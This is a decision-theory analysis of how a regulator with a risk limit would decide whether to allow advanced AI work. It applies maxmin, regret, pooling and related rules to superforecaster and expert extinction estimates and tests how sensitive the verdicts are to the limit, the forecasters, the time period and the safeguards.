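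In the base case, putting the burden of proof on the developer gives the same verdict as maxmin at every limit. To win approval, the developer has to show that interval dominance rules out holding, which it does only if *C* is greater than 3 units. Maxmin allows the work to proceed under the same condition, so both rules have a cut-off of 3%. Putting the burden on those who want to stop the work would lower the cut-off to 0.38%, the same as alpha-maxmin with an alpha of 0.

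A regulator who requires developers to prove their work safe is therefore, in this case, acting on the experts' estimate alone. The objections to maxmin apply here too, including that one high estimate can determine the decision. A developer facing a limit of 1% would have to find evidence strong enough to bring the experts' estimate below 1%, or persuade the regulator that the estimate did not belong in the range.

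The match with maxmin depends on the loss from holding being certain. In the earlier example of a pandemic that AI would have prevented, a regulator with a 1% limit who used maxmin would proceed, because holding could have an expected loss of about 3.5 units, more than the 3 units that proceeding might lose. But the expected loss from holding could also be as low as 1 unit, so a regulator who puts the burden of proof on the developer would still hold. This rule is stricter than maxmin here because the developer has to show that the worst expected result of proceeding is better than the best expected result of holding.

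## Where the rules agree and where they part

Interval dominance leaves the regulator undecided at any limit between 0.38% and 3%, the only range in which the other four rules can lead to different decisions. Below 0.38% the regulator holds under all four, and above 3% it proceeds. In between, the decision depends on how much influence the experts' estimate has under each rule. A partial safeguard narrows the range in which the rules can disagree, but it also leads to different decisions under some rules that previously agreed.

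No published study appears to apply all five rules to the tournament's estimates, so the comparison below is new. Readers can check the arithmetic using the two estimates and the costs.

### The cut-offs on one scale

Alpha-maxmin can have any cut-off from 0.38% to 3%, depending on alpha. Each of the other rules that always picks an option has the same cut-off as alpha-maxmin at some value of alpha, so alpha is a convenient common scale for comparing them.

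| Rule | Cut-off | Alpha with the same cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-maxmin, best case only | 0.38% | 0 |
| Expected utility, equal-weight geometric pooling | 1.07% | 0.27 |
| Expected utility, equal average | 1.69% | 0.5 |
| Minimax regret, ex-ante (the best choice for someone who knew the true probability) | 1.69% | 0.5 |
| Minimax regret, ex-post (the best choice for someone who knew the outcome) | 2.92% | 0.97 |
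| Maxmin | 3% | 1 |

The widest gap in the table, from 1.69% to 2.92%, is between two versions of the regret rule. Ex-post regret is much closer to maxmin than to ex-ante regret. If a regulator announced only that it would "minimise regret", a developer with a 2% limit could not predict the decision.

### Why the rules agree outside the range

If one option has a lower expected loss than the other at every probability in the admissible range, then expected utility, maxmin, alpha-maxmin and both versions of minimax regret all favour it. When the limit is below 0.38%, the better option is holding, because holding loses less than 0.38 units and proceeding loses at least that much. When the limit is above 3%, the better option is proceeding.

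To prove this, call the better option A and the other B.

- Under expected utility, the regulator compares the options at one probability. If that probability is in the range, A has the lower expected loss.
- Under maxmin, take the probability at which A does worst. B loses more than A there, so B's worst expected loss is higher than A's.
- Under alpha-maxmin, take also the probability at which B does best. A loses less than B there, so A's best expected loss is lower than B's. A is ahead on both figures, and therefore on any blend of them.
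- With ex-ante regret, A is the best choice at every probability. Its regret is always zero, and B's never is.
- With ex-post regret, an option's expected regret at a given probability is its expected loss minus what someone who knew the outcome would lose. The regulator subtracts the same amount for both options, so B has more regret at every probability and a higher maximum.

Interval dominance also requires A's worst expected loss to be lower than B's best. In the base case, holding loses *C* whatever the probability, and proceeding has an expected loss between 0.38 and 3 units. One option therefore meets this condition if *C* is below 0.38 or above 3.

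At any limit *T* inside the range, a regulator holds if its alpha is even slightly above (*T* − 0.38%)/2.62% and proceeds if it is even slightly below.

The result assumes that the regulator's pooled probability lies between the two medians. If the regulator used means instead, the pooled probability might be about 5%, as in the illustration based on AI Impacts' survey. With a limit of 4%, the regulator would then hold, whereas every rule applied to the medians leads it to proceed.

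*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) discusses a procedure that divides easy cases from hard ones in the same way. In one example, a prime minister follows expert advisers when they all agree and chooses by maxmin when they disagree.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* shows that maxmin is the only rule that ranks every pair of options and meets two conditions. First, it must follow the advisers when they are unanimous. Second, it must favour a certain option over an uncertain one unless every adviser considers the uncertain one at least as good.

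The first condition is hard to reject, and the other rules satisfy it here whenever the limit is outside the range. The second is much more controversial. Holding is the certain option in the base case because it costs *C* whether or not the AI would have caused extinction. The second condition therefore requires the regulator to hold at every limit between 0.38% and 3%, no matter how credible the superforecasters are.

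### Verdicts on eight limits

The table applies the rules to eight limits, most of them from industrial safety or from proposals about AI. The column for a weight of 0.1 covers both alpha-maxmin with an alpha of 0.1 and linear pooling with that weight on the experts. Both give a cut-off of 0.64%.

| Limit by 2100 | Origin | Maxmin; ex-post regret | Equal average; ex-ante regret | Geometric pooling | Weight of 0.1 | Interval dominance |
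|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | HSE, workers | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed |
| 2% | Close to Jones's 1.9% | Hold | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed | Undecided |
| 1.3% | Illustration | Hold | Hold | Proceed | Proceed | Undecided |
| 1% | The regulator | Hold | Hold | Hold | Proceed | Undecided |
| 0.78% | HSE, public | Hold | Hold | Hold | Proceed | Undecided |
| 0.078% | Target for core damage at new reactors | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold |
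| 0.0078% | HSE, broadly acceptable | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| 0.000078% | Russell, 1 in 100 million a year | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold |

The choice of rule makes no difference at four of the limits. The regulator proceeds at the 7.5% limit, which is two and a half times the experts' estimate, and holds at the three strictest limits. Even the superforecasters' lower estimate is almost five times the reactor target and about 4,900 times Russell's limit.

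At the 2% limit, the decision depends on which version of regret the regulator uses, and at 1.3% it depends on how the regulator averages the estimates. At 1% and 0.78%, the regulator proceeds only if it gives the experts' estimate a low enough weight. With alpha-maxmin or linear pooling, that weight has to be below 0.237 at the 1% limit and below about 0.15 at the 0.78% limit. Geometric pooling allows higher weights, up to about 0.465 and 0.35. A regulator who pooled geometrically and gave the experts a weight of 0.4 would proceed at 1% but hold at 0.78%.

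The rules that favour holding at 1% overlap too much to count as independent support for it. In this case, ex-ante regret and the equal average come from the same sum, and ex-post regret is almost the same as maxmin.

### A safeguard that removes part of the risk

Now suppose the limit is 1%, so holding means a loss of 1 unit, and engineers offer a safeguard that removes 60% of the risk but adds a loss of 0.2 units. At probability *p*, proceeding with the safeguard has an expected loss of 0.2 + 40*p*.

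| Option | Expected loss at 0.38% | Expected loss at 3% | Largest ex-ante regret | Largest ex-post regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0.38 | 3 | 2 | 2.97 |
| Safeguard | 0.352 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.37 |
| Hold | 1 | 1 | 0.648 | 0.996 |

The safeguard has the lowest expected loss of the three options for any probability between 0.33% and 2%. Both pooled estimates, 1.07% and 1.69%, are in that range.

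| Rule | Choice without the safeguard | Choice with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | Hold | Hold |
| Ex-post regret | Hold | Hold |
| Expected utility, equal average | Hold | Safeguard |
| Expected utility, geometric pooling | Hold | Safeguard |
| Ex-ante regret | Hold | Safeguard |
| Alpha-maxmin, alpha of 0.1 | Proceed | Safeguard |
| Interval dominance | Proceed or hold | Any of the three |
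| Maximality | Proceed or hold | Safeguard or hold |

Interval dominance is the only rule that allows the regulator to proceed without protection. The lowest expected loss from proceeding is 0.38 units, which is less than the highest from either alternative, so the regulator can't reject it. Under maximality, the regulator compares options at the same probability. The safeguard is better by only 0.028 units on the superforecasters' estimate and by 1.6 on the experts', so the regulator rejects proceeding without protection. If the lowest estimate were below 0.33%, maximality would allow it too.

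Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report near-consensus that a decision-maker should begin by discarding dominated options. An option is dominated if another is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. People who accept this step can still disagree about whether it rules out unprotected work, because that depends on what counts as a state. If the states are "the superforecasters are right" and "the experts are right", the safeguard is better in both, so unprotected work is dominated. If the states are "the AI would cause extinction" and "it would not", unprotected work is not dominated, because the safeguard wastes 0.2 units in the second state.

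After that step, Dominitz and Manski think there is no single best way to choose, only reasonable ones. They quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson's remark that situations with a best rule "are rare and uninteresting".

The case for some protection is stronger than the case for any particular rule, because a regulator who would otherwise proceed would find the safeguard worth its price on either group's estimate. Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion from an economic model in which a planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, whether or not the model limits how good life can be. The model doesn't show what a real safeguard would cost or how well it would work.

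The safeguard also narrows the span of limits over which the choice of rule matters. The proof above also works for three options if one of them has the lowest expected loss throughout the range. Holding has the lowest expected loss throughout the range when the limit is below 0.352%, and the safeguard does when the limit is above 1.4%, so the rules other than interval dominance can disagree only between those two figures. That span is 40% as wide as the original one because the safeguard leaves 40% of the risk in place.

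### Differences in attitude to ambiguity

At the 1% limit, the regulator can choose only the safeguard or holding. Holding is 0.4 units better if the experts are right, and the safeguard is 0.648 units better if the superforecasters are right. Under alpha-maxmin, the safeguard scores a loss of 0.352 + 1.048 × alpha, which is smaller than holding's loss of 1 unit when alpha is below 0.618.

Two regulators could accept the same estimates, costs and options but have alphas of 0.5 and 0.7. The first would choose the safeguard and the second would hold. This disagreement comes entirely from their attitudes to ambiguity. If 0.5 and 0.7 were instead their weights on the experts' estimate, the regulators would be disagreeing about whom to believe.

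A new option can also change which attitudes lead to the same decision. Without the safeguard, a regulator with an alpha of 0.1 proceeds, and regulators with alphas of 0.5 and 0.7 hold. Once the safeguard is available, the regulators with alphas of 0.1 and 0.5 choose it, and only the regulator with an alpha of 0.7 still holds.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, object that a planner who looks only at the worst-case cost may accept a large loss in every other scenario for a tiny gain in the disastrous one. A regulator who follows maxmin makes a less extreme trade, giving up 0.648 units under one estimate to gain 0.4 under the other.

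They also compared the rules on random problems with two scenarios and three options, drawing every loss at random between 0 and 1. Minimizing the worst loss led to an average loss of 0.343, while minimizing the largest regret led to 0.329, about 4% less. This is modest support for the regret rule, because they treated the two scenarios as equally likely, which favors a rule that, for two options, makes the same choice as weighting the scenarios equally. The result would not persuade someone who thought the worse scenario more likely.

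Here, the ex-post version of regret leads to holding and the ex-ante version leads to the safeguard because they use different standards for what counts as a mistake. Attitude to ambiguity doesn't explain the difference.

### Differences caused by the list of options

Suppose the safeguard costs 0.4 units instead of 0.2. The regulator uses ex-ante regret, first with all three options available and then after a new law bans unprotected work.

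| Option | Expected loss at 0.38% | Expected loss at 3% | Largest regret before the ban | Largest regret after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0.38 | 3 | 2 | |
| Safeguard | 0.552 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hold | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.448 |

The regulator chooses the safeguard before the ban but holds after it, even though the ban removes only an option the regulator was not going to choose. Holding has a smaller maximum regret than either of the other options when compared with that option alone, but it does not have the smallest when all three are available.

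A regulator who uses the equal average holds in both cases, because at an average risk of 1.69% the safeguard's expected loss is 1.076 units. Before the ban, ex-ante regret leads to a different decision only because unprotected work is an option.

When the safeguard costs 0.2 units, the ban has no effect, because unprotected work isn't the best choice on either estimate. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes such reversals as a well-known failure of minimax regret to satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

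Anderson and Zachary show that if an option has the lowest cost in at least one scenario, someone can always design an extra option that makes the original one the choice with the smallest maximum regret. They also prove that, with three or more options, any continuous rule based on regrets that avoids this problem amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. A regulator who wants to use regret without allowing this kind of manipulation therefore ends up weighting the two estimates, as expected utility requires.

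This makes it harder to separate the effect of the list of options from the effect of ambiguity. With a single probability, minimising regret is the same as minimising expected loss, so the list does not affect how the options are ranked. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, proposes identifying ambiguity by whether the ranking reverses when the list changes. On his approach, a regulator whose choice between holding and the safeguard changed after the ban would show that it was not using a single probability.

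Maxmin avoids the reversals, but its recommendations still depend on how a regulator groups its decisions. In another of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a planner considers two identical projects. Approving a project costs 3 in one scenario, and rejecting it costs 4 in the other. If the planner considers each project separately, it should approve both, because a worst cost of 3 is better than a worst cost of 4. But if it considers them together, approving both could cost 6 and rejecting both could cost 8, while approving just one costs at most 4. Under either maxmin or minimax regret, a regulator would therefore approve two such applications if it reviewed them on separate days, but only one if it reviewed them together. Under expected utility, the timing would make no difference, because the expected costs of the two projects add up.

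## Which inputs change the verdict

At a limit of 1%, most of the rules lead the regulator to hold, but that result also depends on the numbers. The regulator might have chosen the wrong limit, forecasters or period. It might also have overlooked how the risk changes if advanced AI arrives, or overestimated how much danger it could remove by holding. Changing one input at a time shows which of these mistakes would reverse the decision.

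### A different limit

The experts' estimate is about eight times the superforecasters', but the proposed limits are much further apart. HSE's limit for workers comes to 7.5% by 2100, about 96,000 times Russell's limit for extinction. All the rules agree at any limit outside the gap between the two estimates, so two people who disagree about AI policy are more likely to be disagreeing about the limit than about how to handle ambiguity.

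The verdict changes more easily when a regulator's limit is close to 1%. If a life is valued at $10 million, a 1% limit means that holding costs each person $100,000. If the true cost were $107,000, a regulator who used geometric pooling would proceed instead of holding. The decision would change at $169,000 with the equal average or ex-ante regret, at $292,000 with ex-post regret, and at $300,000 with maxmin. Nobody can estimate what people would lose by going without advanced AI until 2100 to within 7%, so the verdict from geometric pooling is unreliable. Maxmin's verdict is the hardest to change, because the cost would have to triple.

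The value of a life is also uncertain. Jones's lower estimate, based on the pandemic, would raise a 1% limit to roughly 8%, and the regulator would then proceed under every rule.

### Different forecasters

The next table gives the cut-offs for four sets of estimates. The regulator holds when its limit is below the cut-off.

| Whose estimates | Range | Alpha of 0.1 | Geometric pooling | Equal average; ex-ante regret | Ex-post regret | Maxmin |
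|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reciprocal scorers | 0.088% to 0.24% | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.16% | 0.24% | 0.24% |
| Group medians (base case) | 0.38% to 3% | 0.64% | 1.07% | 1.69% | 2.92% | 3% |
| Sceptics and concerned group, 2023 | 0.12% to 20% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 16.7% | 20% |
| Individual extremes | 0% to 99% | 9.9% | 0% | 49.5% | 49.7% | 99% |

The best scorers are the top fifth of each group at predicting other people's forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute counts only five AI experts among them. If the regulator uses the best scorers' medians, it proceeds at a 1% limit under every rule. If it uses the estimates from the 2023 follow-up project, it holds under every rule that always picks an option, even with an alpha of 0.1. The choice of forecasters can therefore reverse the decision in either direction.

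The follow-up project's question was about existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This question is broader than the tournament's but close enough to extinction for a 1% limit to make sense.

Its wide range also makes the choice between averages matter much more. In the base case, the equal average is 1.6 times the geometric pool. Here it is about six times the geometric pool, a bigger difference than that between the equal average and maxmin. At HSE's limit for workers, 7.5%, two regulators who both followed expected utility and gave the groups equal weight could still make opposite decisions if they averaged the estimates differently.

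The two averages also respond differently when people change their estimates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the concerned group moved from 25% to 20% during the project, while the sceptics moved from 0.10% to 0.12%. The equal average fell from about 12.6% to 10.1% because it depends almost entirely on the concerned group. The geometric pool responds to proportional changes, so it fell only from 1.8% to 1.7%, as the sceptics' rise of a fifth almost cancelled out the concerned group's fall of a fifth.

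The last row replaces the groups' medians with the tournament's most extreme individual answers, zero and near certainty (entered as 99% in the table). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an equally wide gap between two well-known researchers, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

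With this range, the regulator would hold at almost any limit under maxmin and proceed at any limit above zero under geometric pooling, so one person's estimate would determine each result. Replacing the zero with one in a billion would raise the geometric pool only to 0.03%. Ex-post regret is almost the same as maxmin in the base case, but here it nearly matches ex-ante regret, because knowing the true probability is almost as good as knowing the outcome when the range runs from near impossibility to near certainty.

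A regulator might respond by choosing forecasters who know the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least worried. Leaving these researchers out would probably raise the upper end of the range. The finding would be a good reason to exclude them if learning about AI safety made people worried, but people who were already worried may have been more likely to read about it.

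Another response is to reject all the estimates. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these estimates don't come from any validated model or method. It also argues that governments should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

The regulator still has to decide even if this objection is right. If no estimate deserves attention, the risk could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the regulator would hold at a 1% limit under maxmin and both versions of regret. The essay supports the opposite verdict because it puts the burden of justification on whoever wants to restrict the work. So without usable numbers, the outcome depends on who has to prove their case.

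### Mass death as a separate case

The median superforecaster on the 2026 panel put the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.4%, and the median expert put it at 5%. Both estimates exceed the 1% limit that the regulator set for extinction.

But the limit is the loss from holding divided by the loss from the harm, and this harm could be much smaller than extinction. If every death counts equally and a tenth of humanity dies, the loss from the harm is 10 units instead of 100. Holding still loses 1 unit, so the limit rises to 10% and the regulator proceeds under every rule.

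The right answer is probably between the two, because the panel's event includes extinction. Suppose extinction makes up the same share of the risk as in the tournament medians (18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts), and every other catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of humanity. The average loss from a catastrophe is then about 26 units with the superforecasters' share and 32.5 with the experts'. Multiplying by each group's probability of catastrophe gives expected losses from proceeding of 0.63 and 1.63 units.

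Holding loses 1 unit, which is between the two expected losses from proceeding, as in the base case. The regulator holds under maxmin, ex-ante regret and the equal average, although the average loss from proceeding, 1.13 units, is only slightly more than the loss from holding. It proceeds with an alpha of 0.1. Both expected losses are probably too low, because some catastrophes would kill more than a tenth of humanity without killing everyone.

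### A different period

The superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%. Over the eight years from the tournament, that averages about 1 in 8 million a year, well within a limit of 1 in a million a year. Their estimate up to 2100 averages 49 in a million a year, which breaches the limit. The experts' estimate of 0.02% by 2030 averages about 25 in a million a year, so by their estimate the work breaches the limit from the start.

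The table divides each group's total extinction risk into periods. It gives the yearly chance per million for each period, calculated as if all of a group's medians came from one person.

| Years | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2030 | 0.125 | 25 |
| 2031 to 2050 | 15 | 540 |
| 2051 to 2100 | 70 | 390 |
| Average to 2100 | 49 | 390 |

The regulator's limit of 1% by 2100 equals about 130 in a million a year. Until the end of 2030, both groups' figures are far below that, so a regulator who applied the limit year by year would let the work proceed under every rule. From 2031, the limit lies between the two groups' figures. With the equal average, the regulator would hold from then on. With geometric pooling, the risk is about 90 in a million a year from 2031 to 2050 and about 165 afterwards, so the regulator would proceed until 2050 and then hold.

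The forecasts are about when extinction would happen, but the regulator is deciding when to allow the work that might cause it. Research done in 2027 could contribute to a catastrophe in 2045, and nobody can recall a published method or a system that people have copied. The regulator therefore can't conclude from the forecasts that work in the 2020s is safe or that it can wait until 2031 to worry. The figures up to 2030 are the right ones to use only if the regulator could still remove the later danger by stopping the work in 2030.

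The end date matters too. If the regulator kept a total limit of 1% but counted only the years to 2050, the range would run from 0.03% to 1.1%. The regulator would then proceed under the equal average (0.57%), ex-ante regret and geometric pooling, but would still hold, narrowly, under maxmin and ex-post regret. Much of this change arises because 1% over 28 years allows far more risk each year than 1% over 78. Allowing the same yearly risk would mean a limit of 0.36% to 2050, and only geometric pooling would then lead to a different decision from the base case.

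A much longer period almost removes the disagreement. In the follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being. The median was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned. The groups also estimated when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned.

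With any limit below 30% for those thousand years, the regulator would hold under every rule. A limit that ends in 2100 therefore leaves out most of what the sceptics fear. But later generations will have their own chances to prevent a danger that arrives in 2450, so a regulator today has good reason to focus more on this century.

### If artificial general intelligence arrives

The tournament's estimates include futures in which nobody ever builds very powerful AI, but a regulator deciding whether to allow work on such systems may want to know the risk if the work succeeds. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence had arisen by 2070, defining it as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world just as much. In a separate question, participants assumed "transformative AI", defined as a year in which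 the world economy grew by more than 15%.

| Estimate for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Geometric pooling | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.225% | 2% | 0.67% | 1.11% |
| Extinction, given artificial general intelligence by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 2.48% | 3.5% |
| Extinction, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 1.74% | 2% |

The first row covers only those who also took the later survey, and 23 experts answered the questions in the other two. With this smaller group, the regulator would proceed under geometric pooling even without any new assumption. Assuming artificial general intelligence changes that verdict to hold, and also changes the verdict for an alpha of 0.1, where the cut-off rises from 0.4% to 1.5%. Under the other rules, the regulator would hold in both cases.

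The Forecasting Research Institute says the superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled, but the wording of the questions makes that doubtful. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, while the later survey question didn't name a cause. In the tournament, the median superforecaster had already put the probability of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, so the assumption may not have changed the superforecasters' views.

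To find the part due to AI, the regulator would have to subtract the other causes. The superforecasters' separate medians for nuclear war, biological threats and natural disasters add up to about 0.09%, which would leave roughly 0.9% for AI. Subtracting the 0.62-percentage-point difference between their medians for total risk and AI risk would instead leave about 0.4%. Either way, the superforecasters' figure stays below the 1% limit. The experts' 6% also includes other causes, but these would have to account for 5 percentage points to bring it down to the limit.

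AI has advanced greatly since 2022, which makes the assumption more realistic. In the survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that superforecasters now see an 80% chance that most of its panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, their median date is 2047, which implies a chance of roughly 40% by then. The newer definition covers only non-physical work, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large change.

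Forecasters may still be underestimating AI progress. The same panel predicted the longest software task that an AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

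However, faster progress hasn't raised every estimate of the danger. The median superforecaster's estimate of mass death by 2100 barely changed between 2022 and 2026. Either the newer panel has less worried people on it, or superforecasters now think advanced AI is more likely to arrive but less likely to be deadly when it does. But Metaculus users became more worried. Their earlier estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 1.9%, and Growiec and Prettner put AI's share of the site's total at about 3 percentage points in March 2026, though that figure includes near-extinction.

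The progress since 2022 is therefore a good reason to use estimates that assume advanced AI, but a weaker reason to think that both groups' figures should be much higher. The 2026 panel comes closest to what the regulator needs, because it asked about AI-caused deaths under both slow and rapid progress. Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians for experts:

| AI kills over 10% of humanity by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
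|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. If a quarter of the risk of mass death is extinction risk, as the experts' tournament medians suggest, the extinction risk by 2100 is about 0.5% with slow progress and 2.5% with rapid progress. The 1% limit lies between those figures too, so a regulator who trusted only the experts would still need to know how fast AI was advancing.

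### If holding leaves some of the danger

The base case assumes that holding removes all the risk, but other countries might continue the work, or existing systems might already be dangerous. Suppose that holding removes only half the risk. At probability *p*, the regulator then loses *C* + 50*p* by holding and 100*p* by proceeding. Proceeding is better when 50*p* is less than *C*, so when *C* is 1 unit, the regulator should proceed if the risk is below 2%, compared with 1% in the base case.

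| Option | Expected loss at 0.38% | Expected loss at 3% | Largest ex-ante regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0.38 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Hold, removing half the risk | 1.19 | 2.5 | 0.81 |

The equal average of 1.69% is below 2%, so the regulator switches to proceeding. It also switches under geometric pooling and ex-ante regret. It still holds under maxmin, because the worst loss from holding is 2.5 units, compared with 3 from proceeding. It also still holds under ex-post regret and remains undecided under interval dominance.

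The share of the danger that holding must remove to remain the better choice varies greatly from rule to rule.

| Rule | Share of the risk that holding must remove at a 1% limit |
|---|---|
| Maxmin | 33% |
| Ex-post regret | 34% |
| Equal average; ex-ante regret | 59% |
| Geometric pooling | 93% |

Below a third, the losses from holding outweigh its benefits even if the experts are right, and the regulator proceeds under every rule that always picks an option. Someone can therefore believe the experts' estimate, want to be as cautious as possible and still oppose a ban that would not work.

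This reasoning treats the limit as a ratio of costs. A regulator that sees the limit as a duty could call both options unacceptable on the experts' estimate, because even holding would leave a risk of 1.5%, which is above the limit. But it would need some other principle to choose between them.

If holding moved the world from rapid to slow progress, it might remove about 80% of the danger, a rough estimate based on the experts' medians for 2100 in the panel's slow and rapid scenarios. That would justify holding under the equal average, but not under geometric pooling.

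That calculation assumes slow progress would be equally safe whatever caused it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that this is a known weakness of conditional forecasts, because people who ask for them usually want to know what an action would cause. AI might progress slowly because it is hard to build, which would make it less dangerous everywhere. But if a regulator slowed it in one country, developers elsewhere might catch up, and the risk could fall by much less than 80%.

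The study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk also suggests that precautions would leave some danger, though it concerned much smaller disasters. University of Queensland (2026) reports that practical safeguards would cut the number of risks with a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from 18 to 5. Those counts don't show what percentage of the danger would be removed, but they don't support assuming 100%.

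### Evidence that would narrow the inputs

Better evidence about the losses from waiting would help to settle the limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel plans to forecast the benefits of AI in its next survey, which should show how large people expect those losses to be. The survey can't show how those benefits compare with human extinction, so even perfect forecasts would leave part of the limit to judgement.

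The range will be hard to narrow soon, because answering one of the follow-up project's best questions would close only about a twentieth of the gap by 2030. The concerned group's estimate would have to drop from 20% to 1.88% for the equal average to fall to the 1% limit. The groups also want different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about whether researchers can make AI systems pursue their developers' intended goals, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power.

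Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, hopes that smaller, observable disasters might reveal something about larger ones. He describes a new project where AI systems forecast losses ranging from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity. The idea is promising, but the smallest disasters would not help settle this dispute, because a useful test has to be an event that one group expects and the other does not. In the 2026 panel, the superforecasters' median probability of an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was only about 1.1 times the experts'.

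Uncertainty about the effect of advanced AI would be much easier to reduce. Researchers could ask the same people for the probability that AI causes extinction, first with no assumption and then assuming artificial general intelligence arrives by a given date. To measure what holding achieves, they could also ask about the risk with and without a particular ban. AI forecasters could answer many such questions cheaply. But Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

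The last table ranks the inputs by how far changing each one moves the equal average relative to the limit. For comparison, replacing geometric pooling with maxmin multiplies the base-case cut-off by 2.8.

| Input | Change | Factor | Rules whose verdict changes at a 1% limit, or as the limit moves | Evidence that would narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | From Russell's to HSE's for workers | 96,000 | All | Forecasts of what people lose by waiting |
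| Forecasters | From the best reciprocal scorers to the 2023 follow-up project | 61 | All | Events by 2030 that only one group expects |
| Period | Yearly risk to 2100 or only to 2030 | 17 | All that led to holding | Forecasts for each decade, and tests of whether developers can withdraw a system |
| Advanced AI | With or without artificial general intelligence by 2070 | 3 | Geometric pooling; alpha of 0.1 | The same question about AI-caused extinction, with and without the assumption |
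| Danger left after holding | None or half | 2 | Equal average; geometric pooling; ex-ante regret | Forecasts of AI risk with and without a specific ban |
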